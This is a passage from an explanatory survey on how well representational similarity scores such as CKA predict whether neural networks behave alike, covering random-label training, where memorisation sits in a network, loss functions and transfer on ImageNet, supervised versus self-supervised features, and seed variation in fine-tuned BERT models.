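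People who compare feature maps usually have two particular networks, often from different training procedures, and want to know whether they will behave alike. The random-label experiment shows that the distance between feature maps can be a poor guide to this. Two random-label networks have the same accuracy on new images, about the 10% that guessing gives with ten classes, while a random-label network and a true-label network have very different accuracies. In the later hidden layers, both kinds of pair were equally far apart, so one could not tell from the distance which kind one had.

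### What similar early layers mean

Morcos and colleagues suggested that the networks' early layers are similar because any image classifier probably needs detectors for edges and other simple patterns, whatever labels it has to predict. If this is right, a high similarity score in early layers reflects useful features that the networks share.

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) compared a network trained on CIFAR-10's true labels with one trained on random labels and with an untrained network with random weights. All three had nine layers, and the researchers repeated the comparison with five random seeds. In the early layers, the true-label network had what they call "relatively high" CKA values with both of the others. The paper also shows how to change CKA drastically while barely changing a network's accuracy, but this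 experiment involved no such manipulation.

Davari and colleagues then looked at the filters in the first two layers, which they had made 7 by 7 pixels instead of the usual 3 by 3. The filters of the three networks were "drastically different". Linear probes trained on these two layers also reached different accuracies on test images, so they concluded that high CKA does not guarantee similarly useful features. The CKA values were high whether or not the networks started from the same random seed.

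The probes are better evidence for this than the filters are. Rotating a layer's activations before the nonlinearity gives every neuron a new filter that may look nothing like the old one. Linear CKA is rightly unaffected by such a rotation, so two sets of filters can look very different and still produce equivalent feature maps. A difference in probe accuracy, however, means that the classes are easier to decode from one layer than from the other.

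The untrained network has learned no edge detectors, so its high score weakens the edge-detector explanation. The score probably comes from the pixel-level resemblance between images, which early layers preserve whatever their weights. Morcos and colleagues may still be right about their own networks, which they compared with PWCCA. But a high similarity score in early layers is not enough to show that two networks learned the same features there, or that they learned any.

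Networks trained on random labels still learn about the images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, showed that the weights come to align with the principal components of the images, the directions along which the images vary most. These directions do not depend on the labels. Networks pretrained on random labels learned a new set of images faster than networks trained from scratch, even after the researchers accounted for simple effects such as the scale of the weights. Later layers can hide this benefit by specialising in the random labels.

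A network that memorises random labels can fail to classify new images and still provide useful starting weights for training on another task. Some of the early-layer similarity between true-label and random-label networks may come from features that both learn, and some would be present even between untrained networks.

### Where in a network memorisation happens

If networks memorised only in their last layers, that would explain why the early layers are alike in networks trained on true labels and on random labels. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found evidence for memorisation in the last layers by studying the layers of a single network. They randomised some of the training labels, for example half, and measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the classes at each layer. For the mislabelled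 images they did this twice, grouping them first by the random labels used in training and then by their true labels.

Early in training, the network assigned many mislabelled training images to their true classes. By the end, it had memorised their random labels, and its last layers grouped the images by those labels. Its early layers had hardly changed and still grouped the images by what they showed.

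Stephenson and colleagues trace the delay to how the last layer's weights change at the start of training. At that point the network gives every class about the same probability. The weight from neuron $\beta$ to class $\alpha$ then changes roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{label}_i=\alpha]\,\bigl(\phi_\beta(x_i)-\bar\phi_\beta\bigr)$$

where $\phi_\beta(x_i)$ is the neuron's activation for image $i$ and $\bar\phi_\beta$ is its average over all images. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when image $i$ has label $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum covers only the images with that label. If they really are all cats, they share features. A neuron that responds to one of those features is above its average for most of them, and the terms add up. If the labels are random, the "cats" are a random sample of images. The neuron is above its average for some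 and below it for others, and the terms nearly cancel.

This may also explain why Morcos and colleagues' random-label networks ended up so dissimilar. With no shared features to learn from, a network has to rely on chance associations between its features and the labels, and these depend on its initial features. This explanation is an inference from the formula, which covers only the start of training, and neither paper tests it.

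Stephenson and colleagues also tried to undo the memorisation by resetting the last convolutional layer of a fully trained VGG-16 network to its weights from earlier in training, leaving the other layers unchanged. The network's accuracy on test images was then more than 90% of the best it had reached before memorisation began. The change from generalising to memorising layers was abrupt, although the 2018 results had led them to expect a gradual one.

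Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* that the last layers are not responsible for memorisation. They gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images and measured the gradients these images produced in each layer. Together, the mislabelled images produced gradients about as large as those from the correctly labelled 90%, mostly in the opposite direction, and no layer stood out. Restoring a late layer's weights from before memorisation had little effect on how well the network remembered the wrong labels.

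In a stricter test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others and retrained that layer on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The retrained layer had not seen those images since its reset, so the other layers must have held enough information to recover the wrong labels. They also looked for individual neurons or channels involved in memorisation, and found that removing about five was often enough to change the prediction for a memorised image. These neurons and channels were scattered over many layers.

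Differences between the two studies could explain much of their disagreement. Stephenson and colleagues measured repair by the gain in test accuracy, which a network can recover while still remembering many wrong labels. They also used different networks from Maini and colleagues, and usually far more random labels. Maini and colleagues found that the layers that mattered most changed with the network and the task. Studies of language models also disagree. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) reviews some that place factual knowledge in the upper layers of BERT and others that place it in early or middle layers. A study of GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model, found that the lower layers mattered most for reciting memorised passages word for word.

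If Maini and colleagues are right, similarity scores can miss memorisation in networks trained on partly mislabelled data, which is far more common in practice than data with only random labels. Changing five channels in a layer of hundreds would barely affect the layer's score, unless those channels' activations varied unusually strongly. Two networks could therefore look almost identical at every layer even though one had memorised wrong labels that the other had never seen.

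## Nine loss functions on ImageNet

Keeping the true labels and replacing only the loss function is a much milder change than training on random labels, and engineers often do it to gain a little accuracy. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct study of how this change affects a network. Three of the four researchers also worked on the 2019 paper on linear CKA.

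The researchers trained 72 networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They trained eight networks with each of nine losses, all using ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual design. They tuned the settings for each loss separately, so that none would do badly just because its settings were poor.

### What the losses reward

An ImageNet classifier outputs a thousand numbers called logits, one per class. **Softmax cross-entropy**, the standard loss, turns them into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class $y$:

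$$L=-z_y+\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The loss depends only on the differences between the logits $z_k$. It keeps falling as the correct logit moves further ahead of the others, but more and more slowly. A lead of 15 gives almost the same loss as a lead of 30, so images of the same class can remain quite scattered in the penultimate layer (the one before the logits).

**Label smoothing** moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. With a smoothing weight of 0.1, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the other 999. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds every other by $\ln 9001\approx 9.1$, and a larger gap increases the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) shows that a family of such penalties makes training gather the logits around finite targets instead of pushing the classes ever further apart.

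**Cosine softmax** scales the penultimate features and each class's weights to length one. Each logit is then the cosine of the angle between an image's features and a class's weights, divided by a constant called the temperature, plus a bias for the class. Because the length of the features no longer affects the loss, the network has to turn them towards the weights of the correct class and away from those of the other classes.

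**Squared error** compares logits directly with target values, without converting them to probabilities. In this study the targets were 60 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, with extra weight on the correct one. The loss penalises overshooting a target as much as undershooting it, so it is lowest when all images of a class produce identical logits.

Sigmoid cross-entropy, one of the other five losses, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The remaining four keep softmax cross-entropy but either randomly drop penultimate activations (dropout), penalise large final-layer weights more heavily, penalise large logits, or scale the logits to a fixed length.

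### Where the feature maps differ

Kornblith and colleagues computed linear CKA between 18 of these networks, two per loss, on ImageNet validation images. They compared each of the 16 blocks of layers in one ResNet-50 with every block in another. Through most of the network, blocks at the same depth were very similar whatever the loss. Consistent differences began only around block 13. In the last few layers, two softmax networks with different random initialisations were much more similar to each other than a softmax network was to one trained with another loss.

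The share of nonzero activations, a simpler measure than CKA, was also broadly similar across losses in the first three of the network's four stages. In the penultimate layer, it was 92.8% for softmax but under 25% for cosine softmax, squared error and logit normalisation. The researchers repeated the CKA comparison on Inception v3, which has no residual connections, and again found that the loss affected only the later layers.

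### How the networks generalised

All the alternatives except squared error beat softmax on ImageNet by a small but statistically significant margin. To test transfer to eight other image collections, the researchers fitted linear probes to the frozen penultimate layer and also trained the whole network further on each collection (fine-tuning). The table gives accuracies in per cent, with rows ordered by class separation ($R^2$), which the next part defines.

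| Loss | $R^2$ | ImageNet | Cars, frozen | Pets, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned | Eight tasks, fine-tuned (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.349 | 77.0 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 91.2 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid | 0.427 | 77.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 91.8 | 86.3 |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 77.5 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 91.2 | 86.4 |
| Logit normalisation | 0.517 | 77.8 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 91.2 | 85.2 |
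| Extra weight penalty | 0.572 | 77.7 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 86.4 |
| Logit penalty | 0.601 | 77.7 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 91.2 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 91.4 | 85.6 |

The task in Stanford Cars is to identify a car's exact model from 196 options. Cosine softmax is 0.9 points better than softmax on ImageNet but 23.6 points worse on Cars with frozen features. Squared error does slightly better than softmax on ImageNet, but its frozen features reach only 15.3% on Cars. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the training images closest to it in the feature map, also did far worse on Cars with these two losses, so the poor results are not limited to linear probes. Softmax features were also the best, or tied for the best, at detecting five conditions in chest X-rays in tests on a large split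 of the data.

Fine-tuning removes almost all of this difference. On Cars, all nine losses end up between 91.2% and 91.8%, and the averages over the eight tasks lie between 85.1% and 86.4%. The one exception is SUN397, a collection of photographs of places, where fine-tuned softmax networks reached 63.4% and cosine softmax networks 56.9%. That difference accounts for most of the gap between their averages.

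Out-of-distribution accuracy gives a different ranking again. The researchers used five test sets that keep ImageNet's classes but change the pictures, and the alternative losses beat softmax in almost every case:

- newly collected photographs: 65.0% for softmax, up to 65.9% for the alternatives
- photographs chosen because they fool classifiers: 2.7%, up to 4.8%
- sketches: 21.8%, up to 24.8%
- art and other renditions: 36.8%, with the alternatives between 36.3% and 39.2%
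- corrupted images, scored by relative error, so that lower is better: 75.9 for softmax, down to 72.5

Cosine softmax had the best results on sketches and corrupted images, but its frozen features were the second worst on Cars. Which of these two networks generalises better therefore depends on whether the classes stay the same or change.

The networks also differed in which mistakes they made. For each pair, Kornblith and colleagues counted how often both networks gave the same wrong answer on images they both misclassified. Networks trained with the same loss agreed more often than networks trained with different losses. Grouping the networks by agreement separated them by loss, except that it mixed those trained with dropout and those trained with the extra weight penalty. Even the most similar pair gave different answers on 13.9% of all validation images. When the eight networks for each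 loss voted, the two least similar losses, softmax and squared error, disagreed on only 11.5%. Much of the disagreement between single networks must therefore come from random initialisation rather than the loss.

### Class separation

Why are the frozen features of some losses so much worse? Kornblith and colleagues traced this to how tightly a network packs the images of a class together. They measured it with

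$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between the penultimate features of two images of the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average when the two images can come from any classes. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the features. $R^2$ is 0 if images of a class are no closer together than any others, and 1 if all images of a class point in exactly the same direction. When the classes are equally large and every row of the feature map has length one, $R^2$ is also the share of the variance that lies between classes. By this measure, about 65% of the variance in a softmax network lies within classes, against about 15% with squared error.

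Across the losses, $R^2$ had a rank correlation of −0.93 with average accuracy on the eight frozen-feature tasks. Nine losses are a small sample, but there is a plausible explanation for the correlation. ImageNet has a single hummingbird class, while Birdsnap, a transfer task covering 500 bird species, has nine species of hummingbird. Discarding the differences between hummingbirds helps a network classify ImageNet images, because an unusual hummingbird is then less likely to end up among the images of another class. But a probe trained on Birdsnap has to use those differences to tell the species apart. Accuracy on Birdsnap was 55.4% with frozen softmax features, 45.4% with cosine softmax and 21.8% with squared error.

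Shrinking a difference doesn't have to hurt a linear probe, since the probe can multiply a faint feature by a large weight. The researchers tried 45 penalty strengths on the probe's weights, starting near zero, so large weights were available. This suggests that the losses either removed the fine distinctions or left them buried under other variation, rather than just scaling them down, but we can't tell from the experiments which of the two happened.

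Two further results fit this account. The researchers fitted new classifiers for the original ImageNet classes on 40,000 validation images and tested them on the other 10,000. Softmax features did worst, and features with higher class separation did substantially better. In the Pets column of the table, several alternatives are also slightly ahead of softmax. Of the 37 Pets breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, so packing the features of each class tightly does less harm there and may help.

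The nine losses differ in many ways besides class separation, so the correlation alone can't show that separation matters. Kornblith and colleagues therefore kept one loss, cosine softmax, and changed only its temperature. Raising the temperature forces the classes apart. To give the correct class a logit lead of 10, ignoring the biases, the cosines must differ by 0.1 at a temperature of 0.01, and by 0.8 at a temperature of 0.08. These are some of the results, with frozen features for Cars and Birdsnap:

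| Temperature | $R^2$ | ImageNet | Cars | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.236 | 74.9 | 62.9 | 57.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.358 | 77.0 | 58.5 | 56.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.562 | 77.6 | 45.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.06 | 0.693 | 77.5 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| 0.08 | 0.770 | 77.6 | 25.7 | 35.5 |

From 0.04 upwards, accuracy on ImageNet stays the same while accuracy on Cars falls by almost 20 points. At 0.01, cosine softmax is worse than plain softmax on ImageNet but better on Cars and Birdsnap, so the loss function itself does not ruin the features. At 0.02, cosine softmax has about the same class separation and ImageNet accuracy as plain softmax, and their accuracies on Cars differ by less than two points. This is good evidence that class separation, or something that changes with it, makes the features transfer less well.

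But accuracy can rise with little change in separation. Stronger data augmentation (training on more heavily altered copies of the images) raised the softmax network's accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7%, while $R^2$ only rose from 0.349 to 0.353.

### What the similarity scores got right and wrong

Averaging the CKA scores over all layers could hide a large difference in the last few. If the first twelve blocks of two networks scored 0.95 and the last four 0.6 (invented figures), the average would be 0.86. That looks like a close match, but it would be a bad guide to frozen transfer, which depends entirely on the layer where the probe is attached.

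A linear CKA score for the penultimate layer alone would show that the networks differ, but not which has the better features for a new task, because the score is the same in both directions. It might also lead readers to expect a large difference in ImageNet accuracy, when there is hardly any. Class separation is more useful here because it can be computed for each network on its own and measures something that a new task may need.

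The layer-by-layer pattern was much more informative. It showed that the choice of loss mainly affects the last few blocks, which helps explain why models trained with different losses perform almost equally well after fine-tuning. When Kornblith and colleagues compared softmax networks before and after fine-tuning, the later layers had changed more than the earlier ones, although the amount varied a lot between tasks. Fine-tuning therefore makes the largest changes to the layers where the models differ most, and starts from early layers that are much the same for every loss. This explanation fits the results, but the similarity measurements used only ImageNet images. Two early layers could have similar features on those images and still differ on photographs of places, which might be relevant to the exception on SUN397.

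Probes attached to earlier layers show more directly where transferable features are lost. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) trained networks at an ordinary or a high softmax temperature, attached probes at every depth, and tested them on a different dataset from the one used for training. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probe on the last layer was 5% below the best layer at the ordinary temperature and 22% below it at the high one. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the drop grew from 5% to 50%. The high-temperature networks had therefore computed more transferable features at an earlier layer and lost them by the last layer.

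The logits of these networks also varied along far fewer directions, 128 instead of 947 for ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet. The effect depends on the network's architecture, though. VGG-19, an older convolutional network, lost most of its transferable features by the last layer even at the ordinary temperature, and raising the temperature changed little.

### Does tighter packing always hurt transfer?

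The 2020 experiments covered only supervised image classification, with moderately sized networks and datasets. Kornblith and colleagues suggested that larger datasets with more detailed labels might weaken the trade-off, because the training task would then include more of the fine distinctions. Later work has mostly confirmed the trade-off on similar networks, but has also shown that $R^2$ does not fully explain it.

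In *MaxSup*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) again found that ResNet-50 networks trained with label smoothing have worse frozen features than those trained with plain cross-entropy. This held on all six of their transfer tasks, including one on bird species, where accuracy fell from 70.2% to 64.5%. They attribute part of the damage to misclassified images, for which label smoothing penalises the correct class's logit even though another logit is higher, widening the gap between the two. Their alternative, MaxSup, penalises whichever logit is highest. It transferred better than label smoothing on all six tasks, even though its $R^2$ on the training images was higher (0.519 against 0.469).

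The raw distance within classes fits these results better. It was 0.311 for cross-entropy, 0.293 for MaxSup and 0.263 for label smoothing. MaxSup's $R^2$ is higher only because its images are also further apart overall. But the logit penalty does not fit this pattern. Its within-class distance was 0.284, more than label smoothing's, yet its frozen features did worse in a separate test on CIFAR-10, with 72.4% against 74.6%.

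An $R^2$ of 1 is part of neural collapse, an end state of training in which all images of a class have the same penultimate features and the class averages are equally far apart. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a VGG-17 network and found that more collapsed layers transferred worse to new classes but were better at recognising that an image belonged to no known class. They also found that networks trained with cross-entropy scored 17.71 points higher on average across eight transfer datasets than networks trained with squared error, which agrees with the 2020 result, though the experimental design was different. Collapse may therefore help a system that has to reject unfamiliar images, even if it makes transfer worse.

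*Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a general rule that neural collapse by itself destroys transferable features. Its two losses scale features and class weights to length one, as cosine softmax does, but compare each class's weights with all the images in a training batch. The resulting networks score at least 95% on measures of neural collapse, yet Koromilas and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 5.5% in transfer.

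The direction of the collapse may matter more than its amount, which would reconcile the results. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that, in networks trained without labels, a new task with few examples benefits from low variation along the directions that separate its classes, rather than from low variation overall. A supervised loss might likewise suppress variation that blurs the new classes together while keeping the variation that distinguishes them. Neither $R^2$ nor the average distance within classes could detect this, because both add up the variation in all directions.

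## Training with labels and without labels

The nine losses in the ImageNet study all used the same labels. Self-supervised training is a bigger change because it needs no labels and takes its targets from the images themselves. A linear probe on the resulting features can still classify images well, which raises the question of whether the network has learned the same features as a supervised one.

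### Two ways to do without labels

Contrastive training teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image. SimCLR, a well-known method from 2020, makes two copies of every image in a batch by cropping, flipping and recolouring it at random. These copies are called views. The network turns each view into a list of numbers $v$, and the loss for two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image is

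$$L_{ij}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i,v_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i,v_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two lists, $\tau$ is a temperature and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. This is softmax cross-entropy with the matching view as the correct class. In a batch of 4,096 images, each view has to pick out its partner from 8,191 candidates. The loss pulls the two views of an image together and pushes other images away, so the network learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. SimCLR applies the loss to the output of a small extra network, the head, which researchers usually discard after training.

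Reconstructive training hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. The best-known example is the masked autoencoder (MAE). This training doesn't encourage the network to discard an object's position or orientation, because both are needed to put the pixels in the right places.

### Similar in the middle, different at the end

In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021), Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues trained six ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, three with SimCLR and three with labels, each from a different random start. They compared the networks on the 10,000 test images using linear CKA.

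A ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, each of which computes a change and adds it to its input. Grigg and colleagues recorded both the change and the resulting sum in networks trained with and without labels. At the same depth, the sums were very similar between the two kinds of network through most of the blocks, but the changes were similar only in the earliest blocks. The researchers concluded that the two methods learn similar representations in different ways.

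Part of this similarity may come from the early blocks, which were themselves similar, because the accumulated features include everything those blocks computed. If that shared part varies much more than the later additions, it will dominate linear CKA, as colour did in the four-image example. We can't determine from the CKA scores how much of the similarity arises this way.

In the last group of three blocks, the similarity between the two networks' accumulated features fell quickly, but linear probe accuracy kept rising with depth in both. The layers that differed most between the two methods were therefore also the ones where linear probes predicted the classes most accurately.

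Unlike the failures described so far, where the score was high despite a difference in behaviour, here the score fell while both networks were getting better at the same task. Someone who treated similarity to a supervised network as a sign of quality would have concluded that SimCLR's last blocks were harmful.

Two extreme cases show how far apart two useful feature maps can be. Suppose one layer puts all images of a class on a single point, with the $C$ class points equally far apart, and another puts each of the $N$ images equally far from every other image. A linear classifier can separate the classes of these images perfectly in both layers. If the classes are equally large, the linear CKA is

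$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{C-1}{N-1}}$$

which is only 0.03 for 10 classes and 10,000 images. The second layer would be useless for classifying new images, since it records nothing that two cats have in common. SimCLR's features lie somewhere between these extremes, because similar images do end up near each other.

Grigg and colleagues also altered every test image in two ways and computed the CKA between the two feature maps each network produced. SimCLR's features became less sensitive to the alterations with depth, especially in the last few layers. The supervised network's features became more sensitive until the last group of blocks, where the trend reversed slightly. They then compared each layer with a feature map that contained only the class labels. This similarity rose through both networks, but much faster in the supervised network's last blocks. Each network was fitting its own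 objective, and both objectives made the classes easier to separate.

Besides using labels, the supervised networks trained for 300 passes through the data with mild alterations, while the SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 passes with strong alterations. Grigg and colleagues credit SimCLR's success to the intermediate features it shares with supervised training, but they did not test this by changing those features. Stitching, covered in a later section, tests more directly whether a supervised network can use them. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) nevertheless lists the pattern as evidence that vision models with different objectives develop compatible representations.

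*On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Mishra and Galanti, 2025) makes a more controlled comparison. It trains a contrastive network and a supervised one from the same starting weights, with the same batches and the same alterations to the images. The supervised loss differs from the contrastive one only in that it does not push away images of the same class. This difference hardly matters when there are many classes. Tiny-ImageNet has 200, so only about one in 200 of the images that contrastive training pushes away belongs to the same class, and the training mostly pushes different classes apart even though it uses no labels.

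After 1,000 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, the contrastive network and its near-twin had a linear CKA of 0.87. A network trained with another supervised loss, which pulls all images of a class together, had a CKA of 0.043 with the contrastive network. The linear-probe accuracies were much closer than these scores suggest: 44.6% for the contrastive network, 45.8% for its near-twin and 48.7% for the third network. A network trained with ordinary cross-entropy reached 52.6%, the furthest from the contrastive network's accuracy, though its similarity to that network was generally intermediate. The comparison is rough because the accuracies may come from a later point in training than the CKA scores, and the similarity declined when training went on much longer.

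### When similar features did go with similar predictions

Comparing contrastive with reconstructive training supports the similarity scores much better. *Understanding contrastive versus reconstructive self-supervised learning of Vision Transformers* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2022) compared two contrastive models, MoCo-v3 and DINO, with an MAE. Like SimCLR, DINO trains the network to give different views of an image similar features, but it does not push other images away. All three models were vision transformers of the same size, trained on ImageNet. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them together with an extra token, whose final features a classifier can use.

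MoCo-v3 and DINO were very similar by linear CKA, except in their last three blocks. MAE was quite different from both, and its layers did not correspond to theirs at the same depth. The first quarter of MAE resembled the first half of the contrastive models.

The researchers then fitted linear probes and compared their predictions. The F1 score, a measure of overlap, was 0.934 for the two contrastive models, MoCo-v3 and DINO, and 0.88 for MAE and MoCo-v3. However, MAE's probe is less accurate, which limits how far its predictions can agree with the others. The researchers also compared how the probes ranked the classes, which is more informative. MoCo-v3 and DINO had more similar rankings to each other than either had to MAE, even when the comparison included only images that both models in a pair got right, or only images that both got wrong. On the images that both got wrong, the correlations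 were below 0.05 for every pair, so the contrastive models did not share many detailed errors. Three models also provide only one similar pair to compare with two dissimilar ones.

The same team went further in *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023). Two contrastive models with different architectures, one convolutional and one a transformer, were more similar than a contrastive and a reconstructive transformer. The objective therefore mattered more than the architecture. The frozen features also differed in what they were good for:

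| Model | ImageNet, linear probe (%) | COCO detection, all objects | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.8 | 30.0 | 17.6 | 40.8 |
| MoCo-v3 | 76.3 | 28.8 | 15.5 | 40.2 |
| MAE | 67.7 | 30.3 | 18.7 | 39.9 |

The detection columns give average precision, a score out of 100 for locating objects in photographs. DINO's detection figures are for a version trained without its usual mix of large and small crops, because the standard version did better than MAE. MAE is almost nine points behind MoCo-v3 at classifying images but slightly ahead at detection, where its lead comes from small objects. As with the nine losses, the low CKA correctly indicated that the models differed, but not which one to choose.

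Shekhar and colleagues trained an image generator to recreate pictures from the features to see what information the features contained. Pictures generated from contrastive features sometimes faced the opposite way from the original, while those generated from MAE features always faced the same way. Contrastive training had removed information about left-right orientation, which rarely matters for naming an object. MAE also spreads class information over several layers. A probe on all its layers reached 70.1%, a gain of 2.4 points, whereas the contrastive models lost about half a point.

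The strongest evidence comes from fine-tuning MAE with labels, which made its features highly similar to those of MoCo-v3, a model trained without labels. MAE also behaved more like MoCo-v3. Pictures generated from its features now faced either way, and a probe no longer benefited from the earlier layers. So the similarity score rose along with independently measured changes in what the features contained.

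Contrastive and supervised networks may differ in the same kind of way. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, compared two supervised classifiers with DINOv2, which combines several self-supervised losses, and iGPT, which learns to predict the next pixel. Instead of CKA they used information imbalance, which takes each image's nearest neighbour in feature map A and looks up how close that neighbour is in B:

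$$\Delta(A\to B)\approx\frac{2}{N}\,\bigl\langle r^B \mid r^A=1\bigr\rangle$$

The brackets denote the average rank in B of the images that rank first in A. A value of 0 means that each image's nearest neighbour in A is also its nearest neighbour in B, and a value near 1 means that the neighbours from A are no closer in B than random images. Unlike CKA, the measure can give different values from A to B and from B to A. DINOv2's late layer predicted the neighbours in a supervised vision transformer with an imbalance of 0.4 or less, but the imbalance in the other direction reached about 0.6. DINOv2 therefore seems to keep information that the classifier lacks.

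Some of this information concerns colour, edges and texture. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared one of these properties with it, compared with about 15% for random neighbours. The share fell clearly in the late layers of the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. The training objective is a plausible explanation, since the colour of the lawn isn't needed to label an image once the dog in it has been recognised. It may not be the whole explanation, because the models also differ in size, training data and architecture.

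### From one dataset to another

All these comparisons used one or two image datasets. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) tested whether the results would carry over to other datasets. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues took 64 pretrained vision models, of which 30 were supervised, 20 were self-supervised and 14 were trained to match images with text. On each of 23 datasets, they computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models, using one late layer from each model. They then correlated the 2,016 scores from each dataset with those from every other dataset.

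The average correlation between model pairs' similarity scores on different datasets was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Two models that are more similar than most on one dataset will therefore usually be more similar than most on another. But the scores on one dataset account for only about 57% of the variation in the scores on the other. The correlation also doesn't measure whether the scores themselves stay the same. If every score dropped by 0.3 from one dataset to the next, the correlation would be perfect, but two models with a CKA of 0.8 on the first dataset would have a CKA of 0.5 on the second. The scores varied a lot between datasets, especially for pairs with middling similarity. For example, many supervised models were very similar on photographs of pets but much less similar on ImageNet.

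The training objective had the largest effect on how consistently similarities between models held across datasets. Similarities were most consistent among self-supervised models and least consistent between supervised and image-text models. Model size had a modest effect, and architecture had little.

Ciernik and colleagues suggest that supervised and image-text models learn features tied to the categories in their training data, and that these features become unreliable on images outside those categories. They also offer two explanations for the self-supervised result that give self-supervised training less credit. The layer they used may be further from the output in self-supervised models, and these models' training tasks vary widely. That variety alone could raise the correlation, because the order of widely spread scores is easier to preserve than the order of nearly equal ones.

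Training data is another possible confounder, because all the models trained on the largest collections were image-text models. The researchers chose six reference models, a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer for each of the three objectives, and compared each with the rest. Similarities to the self-supervised models were again the most consistent. This comparison controls for architecture and roughly for size, but not for training data, which clearly has some effect. In a separate test of four supervised architectures, similarities were more consistent among networks trained on photographs of places than among those trained on ImageNet. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* also reports that, in many settings, models whose training data or tasks overlap more have more similar representations.

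### Similarity and gaps in accuracy

Ciernik and colleagues also tested whether models with similar features perform alike. For each dataset, they fitted a linear probe to every model and correlated each pair's CKA with the difference between the two models' probe accuracies. If similar features lead to similar performance, the correlation should be strongly negative.

The result depended on the dataset:

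- **Datasets with one kind of object**, such as flowers or pets: strongly negative, except for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.
- **Datasets with many kinds of object**: very variable, and weak on ImageNet.
- **Specialised images**, such as medical scans and satellite pictures: weak or absent.
- **Structured images**, such as textures: strongly negative, but there were only three such datasets.

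Many pairs of models had high accuracy but low similarity on ImageNet, while no pairs did on flowers. Ciernik and colleagues think this is because ImageNet photographs contain many clues, including the background, so models can use different features to reach the right answer, whereas fewer features distinguish one flower from another. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have many kinds of object but little background, fit this explanation because their correlations were more like those for datasets with a single kind of object. However, the researchers did not measure the amount of background, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The weak results on specialised images may have a simpler cause, as both the similarities and the accuracy gaps varied less there.

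Models with similar feature maps perform alike on the flower photographs, but on ImageNet similarity is only weakly related to performance. A high similarity score on one dataset supports a general claim about two networks only if the score would also be high on other data and a high score there would go with similar performance. The first condition holds only in part, and the second fails on some datasets.

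## Models that differ only in their random seed

Changing the training objective changes many things inside a network at once, so it is hard to tell which of them affects a similarity score. A cleaner test compares networks that have the same architecture, data, labels and loss, and differ only in their random seed. The seed determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights of new layers and the order of the training examples. If these networks still generalise differently, a useful score should be lower for pairs that behave less alike.

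### One hundred BERT models

The best-known example is McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020). They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times on MNLI, changing only the seed. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 models had similar accuracy on new MNLI pairs.

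On one part of HANS, a test set built to expose shortcuts, the accuracies of the 100 models ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. In MNLI, if all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first, the first usually implies the second, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. This part of HANS contains only pairs where that rule gives the wrong answer. For example, "the lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "the judge thanked the lawyer", although both use the same words. A model that relies entirely on word overlap gets 0% on these pairs.

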